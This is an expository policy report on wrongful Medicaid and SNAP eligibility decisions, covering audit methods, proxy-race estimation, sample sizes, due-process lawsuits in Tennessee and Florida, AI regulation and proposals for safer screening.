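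Sigaud and colleagues estimate that such shifts between groups affected 4.4 million people in 2019 and cost the federal government $8.3 billion. They infer this from enrolment trends in states with and without the expansion. Some of the shifts were lawful. For example, a woman who becomes pregnant after enrolling as an expansion adult may stay in that group.

State audits can be more direct, but their samples are often small. Missouri's state auditor reviewed 60 enrollees and found one who was ineligible and four whose eligibility the state had failed to recheck, according to KCUR (2020). If the sample was random, the true rate of ineligibility could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The auditor also found that the state's system had wrongly removed people.

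When Missouri's new eligibility system couldn't manage cases accurately in 2014, staff bypassed it so that eligible people wouldn't lose services. A later audit found that the state had paid millions for ineligible people, according to *Audit of Medicaid managed care program in Missouri finds millions wasted*, a report by the local radio station KTTN. Bypassing the system to protect eligible people seems to have caused these payments.

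Wrongful inclusion therefore happens, though these figures don't show how common it is today. The evidence on wrongful denials is weaker still, because PERM and SNAP's payment error rate both leave out people who were refused. Federal regulations require each state to review at least 200 Medicaid denials and terminations in the two years between its PERM reviews, but these reviews don't produce a national rate of wrongful denial. Appeals reveal some wrongful denials, but only among people who knew they could appeal and managed to.

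### Checking the reasons in denial notices

When an agency refuses or ends a benefit, it must send a notice explaining why. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks whether the stated reason supports the decision under the rules of CalFresh, California's SNAP program.

The system uses a language model, OpenAI's o1, to translate each CalFresh regulation into a logical rule, such as "if gross income is above the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible". The model also translates the reason given in the notice. A separate program, a solver, tests whether the rules, the facts of the case, the reason and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it lists the rules involved in the contradiction.

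In one real case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the limit used in the test was $2,082. The solver accepted the explanation. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

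They tested the system on 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, and on the same 50 with the outcome reversed. It classified 90% of the cases about student status correctly, and all of those about income, residency, citizenship and assets. It was less accurate at naming the right rules, scoring 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and irrelevant rules.

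Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, but the errors in real notices are usually subtler. An agency might cite a rule that has an exception, or give a reason too vague to test. Because the language model translates both the regulation and the notice, it could misread the same term in both and hide a conflict. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla chose cases that depended on a single rule, while many real decisions involve several.

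A notice can also pass the check when the decision is wrong. If a state told Dana that her income of $2,200 was above the $1,835 limit, the reason would support the refusal even though she no longer earned $2,200. The tool could help an agency catch incoherent notices before mailing them, but someone would still have to check that the facts in each notice are correct.

### Comparing groups without recorded race

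An agency reviewing its denials may want to know whether it wrongly refuses Black applicants more often than White ones. If it hasn't recorded applicants' race, an auditor can estimate it from their surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each group with where members of each group live.

To keep the example to two groups, suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black residents of the country and 0.01% of all White residents. The estimated probability that she is Black is

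(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.01) = 57%.

An auditor who must give each person a single racial label would label someone with a 57% probability of being Black as Black, with a 43% chance of being wrong. Such errors mix the groups and tend to make gaps between them look smaller. Suppose 15% of denials are wrong for Black applicants and 10% for White applicants. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are White, and a tenth of those labelled White are Black, the auditor would measure rates of 13.75% and 10.5%, a gap of 3.25 percentage points instead of 5.

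Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that inferred race can also make a gap look larger than it is. They used records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and matched each voter to the average car insurance price for their ZIP code, age and gender. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had said they were Black, but the method labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

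| Gap in average monthly premium between Black and White voters | |
|---|---|
| Using the race voters reported | $2.66 |
| Expected from the mixing of groups alone | $1.71 |
| Actually measured with inferred race | $3.42 |

Inferring race made the measured Black–White gap too large because the errors weren't random. The method relies partly on address, so it tends to label White people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly White areas as White. If prices are higher in mostly Black areas, the measured gap partly reflects differences between neighbourhoods rather than between Black and White people. The gap was still too large after Xin and colleagues accounted for age, gender, and the area's poverty, unemployment and family income. For Asian and Hispanic voters, inferred race made the unadjusted gap slightly too small.

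The distortion could be smaller in benefit decisions than in the premiums, which were ZIP code averages and so closely tied to place, but it could still occur. If the office serving a mostly Black neighbourhood loses more documents than other offices, White residents there will also be wrongly denied more often, and the method will count many of them as Black. Xin and colleagues describe earlier work that calculates the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single figure, though a wide range may not settle whether a gap exists.

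Auditors can learn little about disability from names and addresses, and Medicaid's own categories miss many disabled people who qualify through low income, so auditors have to ask people directly. Asking only the people in the review sample costs less than asking every applicant and keeps the answers away from the staff who decide cases. Auditors testing only for errors in the code don't need to ask, because they can use simulated households based on the census survey, which records both race and disability. But simulated households can't reveal a gap caused by lost documents or unanswered phones.

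### How many denials to review

To find out whether wrongful denials are more common in one group than in another, a state can draw a random sample of denials from each group and have trained reviewers determine whether each person was eligible. If 10% of denials are wrongful in one group and 15% in the other, the samples must be large enough to distinguish that difference from chance.

By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the sample needed from each group:

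*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682.

A slightly more exact calculation gives 686, so the state should plan to review about 690 denials in each group, or 1,380 in total. At two hours each, the reviews would take one full-time reviewer about a year and a half. A state that reviewed only the federal minimum of 200 denials, split equally between the groups, would detect this gap about one time in five. Finding no significant difference in such a small sample would be poor evidence that the groups fare equally.

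Detecting a smaller gap requires far more reviews. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 12% takes about 3,800 in each group. Faulty labels also increase the number of reviews needed because they shrink the measured gap. With the inferred-race labels in the example above, the gap shrinks to 3.25 points, and the state needs nearly 1,600 reviews in each group.

The reviewers can't rely on the agency's file, because missing or outdated information in it may have caused the denial. They have to contact people, many of whom have moved or won't reply. If half respond, the state must draw about 1,380 cases from each group to complete 690 reviews, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't. Procedural denials are the hardest to resolve but should stay in the sample, since leaving them out would remove many of the likely mistakes.

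The share of denials that are wrong also differs from the share of eligible applicants who are wrongly denied. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and every approval is correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 800 |
| Denied | 500 | 200 |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 10% | 15% |
| Eligible people wrongly denied | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongful exclusion rate | 50/550 = 9.1% | 30/830 = 3.6% |

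Group B's denials are more often wrong, but an eligible person in group A is more than twice as likely to be denied as one in group B. The state also needs to review a sample of approvals to estimate how many people in each group were eligible.

Even a large sample of decisions leaves out people who never applied, including anyone put off by a faulty screener. The auditor has to find them separately, usually by surveying residents and working out who qualifies. If 5% of residents are eligible but not enrolled, interviewers must speak to about 2,000 people to find 100 such people. Looking for people who get SNAP but not Medicaid would be cheaper, because the state already knows their incomes. However, it would miss everyone who gets neither.

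## Legal and policy responses

An audit can show that a state denies benefits to eligible people, but it does not restore those benefits. In the United States, people can appeal to the agency or go to court. Courts have been most willing to intervene when a state failed to explain its decisions. They can do less about outdated wage records, and very little about harm that people suffer only because they are poor.

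### The right to notice, reasons and a hearing

The main precedent is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970 in favour of welfare recipients in New York City. The Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law, and the Court treated welfare benefits as a kind of property for people who qualify. It held that the city had to offer a hearing before ending anyone's benefits, because a family that wrongly loses them may have nothing to live on while it waits for one. The family must get timely notice of the reasons. At the hearing, it can present evidence, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official must decide the case on the law and the evidence.

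Medicaid's rules follow this decision. States must normally send notice at least ten days before they end coverage, and people who ask for a hearing within that time usually keep their coverage until the ruling. Applicants also have a right to a hearing, even if the state has never answered them. In *Wilson v. Gordon* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld an order that made Tennessee offer hearings to people whose applications were overdue. States have 90 days to decide applications based on disability and 45 days to decide all others. Without this right to a hearing, someone whose application was lost in a computer system would have no denial to appeal.

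How much process the Constitution requires depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case. Judges weigh the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of a wrong decision, how far an extra safeguard would lower that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. In rough terms, a safeguard is worth having when

*d* × *a* > *c*,

where *d* is the drop in the chance of a wrongful termination, *a* is the harm such a termination does and *c* is the cost per case. For example, a clearer letter that costs an extra $3 and prevents one wrongful termination in 200 is worthwhile if each of those terminations does more than $600 of harm. Automation ought to help recipients here, because programmers only have to rewrite a letter once.

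In practice the right is hard to use against software. The judges in *Goldberg* had in mind a caseworker who had decided one family's case and could answer questions about it. A computer-generated letter may give only a stock phrase. Dana, the delivery driver, has nothing to check if the letter says only that her income is too high, but if it lists $2,200 a month from the warehouse for January to March, she can see which figure is out of date. A complicated formula is even harder to dispute, and recipients in Arkansas and Idaho had to sue before they learned how the formulas used in their cases worked.

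Hearings also correct one case at a time. Suppose a programming fault wrongly ends coverage for 10,000 people, and 300 of them appeal and win. The state restores their coverage, but the other 9,700 stay uninsured and the fault remains when the next month's renewals begin. To get the system changed, people usually have to bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

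### Tennessee's eligibility system

Thirty-five children and adults sued TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, in 2020. Deloitte had built the state's eligibility system, TEDS, which launched in 2019 with several faults. According to Upturn and its partners, TEDS sometimes failed to link newborns to their mothers, which left the babies with gaps in coverage. It also loaded Social Security data incorrectly, so it found people ineligible whose past federal disability payments should have qualified them. The state identified that error in 2019 but didn't fully fix it until 2020, and people kept losing coverage in the meantime.

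On August 26, 2024, after a five-day trial, a federal judge ruled for the plaintiffs. The National Health Law Program, one of the groups that brought the case, reports in its *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) that TennCare violated the Constitution's Due Process Clause, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The violations concerned the termination notices, the state's handling of hearings, and its failure, partly because of TEDS, to screen people accurately for disability-related coverage. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) highlights the allegation that the state didn't always check whether people qualified in another category before ending their coverage. For instance, a parent whose child turns 19 may lose one route to Medicaid but still qualify through a disability.

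The ruling settled whether Tennessee had broken the law, but deciding what the state should do about it is harder. The plaintiffs had asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) to restore coverage to every class member who lacked it until the state had properly rechecked their eligibility. TennCare (2024) objected that this would mean reinstating hundreds of thousands of people, none of whom had testified, and handing parts of the programme to an outside expert. The objection has some force, because many decisions made through an unlawful process can still be correct, but only the state could find out which ones were.

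### Florida's termination letters

The more recent case is only about termination notices. Florida has used one mainframe for 35 years to decide eligibility and write these notices, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). Three Floridians sued in August 2023, soon after the pandemic pause on renewals ended. In three months the state had told more than 182,000 people that they no longer qualified.

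Florida argued that its letters didn't have to give individual facts or explain the law. It said that the public is presumed to know the law and that anyone with questions could phone the call centre or visit an office, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). But during the unwinding, the average Spanish-speaking caller waited more than two hours to reach a person at the call centre, according to the Campaign for Community Healthcare's *Seamless, Accountable & Fair* (2026), a joint report by nine civil rights and health groups.

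In January 2026, Judge Marcia Howard ruled that the letters violated due process. She found that they "border on the incomprehensible", according to the National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer*. She refused to put people back on Medicaid automatically but ordered the state to send them adequate notices, which could lead to hearings about reinstatement (Saunders, 2026). Her order falls between Tennessee's position and what the plaintiffs there had wanted, since it gives everyone a real chance to object without requiring the state to cover people who no longer qualify.

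Florida asked the appeals court to suspend the order and lost. The state had to pause terminations until it corrected the notices. It also had until May 1 to send corrected notices to people without coverage or reinstate them (Florida Health Justice Project, *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*, 2026). The state had maintained that it couldn't fix the notices, but under the court order it did so within months (Venkatasubban, *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*, 2026). This will make it harder for officials elsewhere to argue that an old computer system prevents them from making similar fixes.

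On November 4, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld Howard's ruling. The judges said families could not tell whose coverage was ending or why (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*). The permanent order therefore stands, and Florida must send a clear, individual notice saying who will lose coverage and why before it ends anyone's Medicaid because of income. The order doesn't cover people who lose coverage because a form never arrived, and it doesn't require the state's income data to be accurate.

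Future cases may look more like Florida's than Tennessee's. The Campaign for Community Healthcare argues that the Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible for families to sue states for violating the Medicaid Act, most recently in a 2025 case about Planned Parenthood in South Carolina. Families can still bring due process claims because those come from the Constitution. But these claims mostly concern notices and hearings, so people have little recourse if a state clearly explains a decision based on bad data.

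### Going after the contractor

These lawsuits were against the states. In January 2024, Upturn and two other groups instead filed a complaint against Deloitte under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The groups say Deloitte's claims of consistent, accurate decisions are deceptive, and that the harm is unfair because people on Medicaid in Texas can't choose another provider's system. They asked the Commission to investigate and order the company to stop.

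A successful complaint against Deloitte to the Federal Trade Commission could do more than a lawsuit in one state, since Deloitte had eligibility contracts with at least 20 states. However, only the Commission can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, and it doesn't have to act on a complaint. Deloitte can also argue that the state is its customer and decides how the system should work. The groups that filed the complaint relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

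### Whether discrimination law protects the poor

Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not poverty. The Supreme Court has held that poverty alone doesn't entitle a group to special constitutional protection, so a state needs only a rational reason for treating poor people differently. If a system sends far more forms to gig workers than to salaried workers, the gig workers have no discrimination claim unless they can connect the difference to a protected trait.

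The Campaign for Community Healthcare reports that among people whose Medicaid ends in routine renewals, 52% of Latinos and 48% of African Americans are still eligible and lose coverage over paperwork, compared with 40% of White people. Lawyers call this a disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intends it. An agency can defend the practice by showing that it is necessary and that no less harmful alternative would work as well.

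It has become very hard to act on evidence of racial disparities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination, which left disparate impact to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump told those agencies to stop giving priority to such cases, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. Those regulations don't govern Medicaid, which comes under HHS, but Trump's instruction covers the whole government. As a result, neither a Black family in a state with a bad renewal process nor a willing federal enforcer can readily bring a disparate-impact case. Supporters of the change argue that disparate-impact rules push agencies towards racial quotas.

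Disability law is stronger because it requires agencies to make reasonable changes so that disabled people can use a programme, even if no one meant to exclude them. The Tennessee ruling applied the ADA on this basis. An earlier Tennessee case, *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), shows the limits of this protection. The Supreme Court let the state cut the hospital days that Medicaid covered from 20 a year to 14, although disabled people were more likely to need the extra days. A disabled person therefore has a stronger claim to help with a form than to a higher income limit or more hours of care.

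The National Health Law Program explains that a 2024 federal rule also addresses discriminatory "patient care decision support tools". The rule is about decisions on care, so it fits a home-care questionnaire better than a program that compares wages with an income limit.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The main federal policy on government AI is an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, including their access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so a state that runs its own Medicaid system doesn't have to follow it.

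Biden's executive order told HHS and USDA to advise states on automated systems in benefit programmes, and both agencies published guidance in April 2024. When Trump revoked the order, the guidance lost its backing. USDA can still control how states use AI in SNAP because SNAP law gives it that power.

In 2024 CMS issued the most useful federal rule for enrollees, though it didn't mention AI. Written to simplify Medicaid enrollment, the rule gave older and disabled people, among other things, protections that MAGI enrollees already had, such as a prefilled renewal form, at least 30 days to return it, and no more than one regular renewal a year. The 2025 reconciliation law bars CMS from enforcing much of the rule until October 2034. States can still adopt many of these practices.

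State AI laws vary. Connecticut requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for discrimination. California agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about benefits must disclose it and explain how to reach a human. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI designed with the intent to discriminate, but under its law a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI that affects access to essential government services, among other things, but later postponed its February 2026 start date. In December 2025, Trump called for federal legislation to override many state AI laws, but not those on states' own use of AI.

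The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess how the system would affect people's rights before first using it, and people can ask what part the system played in a decision.

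These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. A separate data protection law already restricts decisions that computers make alone, although national laws can permit such decisions.

The EU AI Act would have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check, but it would probably not cover most of the software used to decide Medicaid cases, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Most AI laws have the same gap. A legislature that wants to protect people on Medicaid would do better to regulate the decision to end coverage, whatever kind of program is used to make it.

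### Proposals to make screening safer

Most proposals try to improve the screening process, while a few would reduce how much screening there is.

| Proposal | Error it addresses | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decision before any denial | Software faults and unread documents | Staff time | Reviewers tend to go along with the computer |
| No denial for missing data | Procedural disenrolment of eligible people | Payments for people who no longer qualify | People who have become ineligible have no reason to reply |
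| Public impact statements and audits | Badly designed formulas and untested models | About $0.40 per enrollee a year for audit teams | Statements can become a formality |
| Penalties for vendors | Faults in a contractor's code | Higher bids | It is hard to separate the vendor's mistakes from the state's choices |
| Public error reports and contracts | Faults that continue unnoticed | Reporting and legal work | Vendors can report only the errors that someone has found |
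| Longer coverage periods | Losses at renewal | Payments for people whose income has risen | Some people stay covered after they stop qualifying |
| Enrolment from SNAP or tax records | Losses over forms and proof of income | Payments based on old information | Circumstances may have changed |

**Human review** would take fewer staff than it might seem. About 870,000 of the people due for renewal in April 2026 lost coverage for procedural reasons. Reviewing each case for ten minutes before ending coverage would take 145,000 hours, the monthly work of about 900 full-time employees nationwide. Reviewers would catch families whose forms had arrived but had not been processed. They would learn little from an empty file unless they also phoned the family. A reviewer who has to clear 48 cases a day may also start approving whatever the system proposes, much as doctors corrected little of the bias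 in the health-cost program.

*FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid* (Yang, 2026) proposes independent review of algorithmic denials by the private plans that manage care for Medicaid patients. An independent clinician would review any appealed denial afresh and issue a binding decision within 15 business days, at $500 to $700 a review. A pattern of reversals would automatically trigger an audit of the system. If states adopted the idea for eligibility decisions, these audits could be the most valuable part, because a few successful appeals would prompt a check of the system that decides everyone else's case.

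A ban on denials for missing data would protect people who never received the state's letter asking for it. But states would also keep paying for people who threw the letter away after finding a job with insurance. That costs money even if they never see a doctor, because states pay many private plans a fixed fee for each enrollee. The Campaign for Community Healthcare suggests a narrower rule that would let a state end coverage for procedural reasons only if it had first renewed a minimum share of people using data it already had. This seems better, since it puts pressure on states that ask for forms they don't need. Ten states renewed 65% of people this way during the Medicaid unwinding, while the ten with the lowest rates renewed 22%.

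**Public impact statements**, proposed by Yang, would require plans and vendors to disclose a system's purpose, data, known limits and results for different groups before they use it. The public could comment on the riskiest uses. Audit teams of nurses, data scientists, lawyers and patient advocates would then test the system, and a state could suspend it if it failed. Yang wrote the plan for decisions about care but says it could extend to eligibility. At $0.40 a person, audit teams for all 66.7 million people on Medicaid would cost about $27 million a year.

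The case for publication is based largely on Missouri, where advocates could test a draft home-care formula before it cut anyone off, and Arkansas, where they could not. Upturn goes further in its comments to CMS, arguing that changing an eligibility formula amounts to changing a regulation, so states should open it to public comment. A state would need an exception for urgent repairs, or a known fault could keep ending people's coverage during the comment period. Statements also do little to expose programming errors, since no developer would have written down that a system wrongly drops children when their parents' form is missing.

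The latest proposals from Congress, none of which is law, centre on penalties for vendors. On October 20, 2026, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock published the results of a year-long inquiry into Deloitte and four other contractors. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026), they want vendors to pay when system failures wrongly remove people and to make repairs at no extra cost to states. They also call for quarterly error data, public access to contracts and performance records, and independent audits.

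Federal and state governments spent $9.0 billion on Medicaid computer systems in fiscal year 2025, including systems that pay claims, and 82% of it went to contractors. The federal government can pay 90% of development costs, so a state may owe only $2 million of a $20 million upgrade. The state therefore has little reason to bargain hard over who pays for mistakes. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) reports that fixing errors can take years.

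Penalties may not change much while states have so few companies to choose from. Many states accept bids only from firms with Medicaid experience, as Healthcare Dive points out, and a vendor facing penalties can charge more. States and vendors would also argue over who was responsible for each error. Deloitte told the senators that government officials make the eligibility decisions. None of the companies gave the senators the contracts they had asked for, so outsiders can't check who is responsible for what. Publishing the contracts is the sensible first step, and it costs little. Upturn proposes paying vendors only after they have shown that a system works, which would avoid some of these arguments by requiring proof before any harm occurred.

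The senators opened the inquiry because they were concerned that faulty systems wrongly deny coverage to thousands of eligible people each year (Senate Finance Committee, 2025, letter to Deloitte). They also argue that the new work rules could bring vendors more business while states and enrollees bear the consequences of errors. Deloitte says its pay doesn't depend on disenrolment, and Conduent says its pay generally falls when enrolment falls. The senators' report gives no estimate of how many people might lose coverage because of vendors' errors.

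Other critics worry more about people who get Medicaid without qualifying. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, estimates that the expansion had about 9 million improper enrollees in 2024, costing federal taxpayers nearly $33 billion. The estimate is disputed, but the concern is relevant to how penalties are designed. A vendor penalized only for wrongful removals has an incentive to approve doubtful cases. States now have the opposite incentive, because the federal penalties they face apply only to wrongful payments. A contract that penalized both errors would be fairer to taxpayers and enrollees.

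### Screening people less often

These proposals all keep the number of checks the same, but a state could reduce errors from every cause by checking people less often. In its comments, Upturn urges states to assume, as far as possible, that people remain eligible. Since 2024, federal law has required states to cover most children for 12 months at a time, even if the family's income rises. The 2025 law, however, increases checks on expansion adults by requiring renewals every six months.

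The trade-off in requiring an extra renewal depends on how well a state runs its renewals. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 expansion adults halfway through the year, 900 still qualify. An extra renewal finds the 100 who don't, but 5% of the eligible people, or 45, lose coverage over paperwork. Paragon's figures imply a federal cost of about $3,700 a year for each improper enrollee, so skipping the renewal would cost about $185,000 over six months, or roughly $4,100 for each eligible person who keeps coverage as a result. In a state where 15% of eligible people fail to complete the renewal, skipping it would save coverage for 135 of them at about $1,400 each. Neither per-person figure includes the cost of the eligible people's own care or the staff time the state saves.

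Simplifying the eligibility test would go further. The Campaign for Community Healthcare wants people to qualify automatically if last year's tax return shows a low enough income or if they receive SNAP. It estimates that this would remove the paperwork at renewal for at least 80% of enrollees in every racial group, and allow at least 75% of uninsured people to enrol without forms. Colleges already use the previous year's tax data to award student aid, and more than 90% of people who get help with Medicare drug costs qualify through another programme.

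This plan would also change what counts as an error. If the law asks about last year's income, someone who got a raise in March is still eligible in June, and their benefits are not improper payments. Critics can fairly reply that the government would be spending the same money and only have stopped calling it an error. The problem is more serious for applicants whose income has fallen. A woman who lost a good job last month would fail a test based only on last year's tax return, so she would still need a way to qualify on her current income.

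SNAP data are more current, and states can use them without waiting for Congress to rewrite the income test. Since 2009, states have been able to use SNAP's findings to enrol children, and some now accept SNAP's income figure for Medicaid more generally. But the method reaches only people on SNAP, and SNAP enrolment is falling. As states tighten their checks to avoid the new penalties for payment errors, an eligible family that loses its food benefits over a missing payslip could also lose the easiest route to health insurance.
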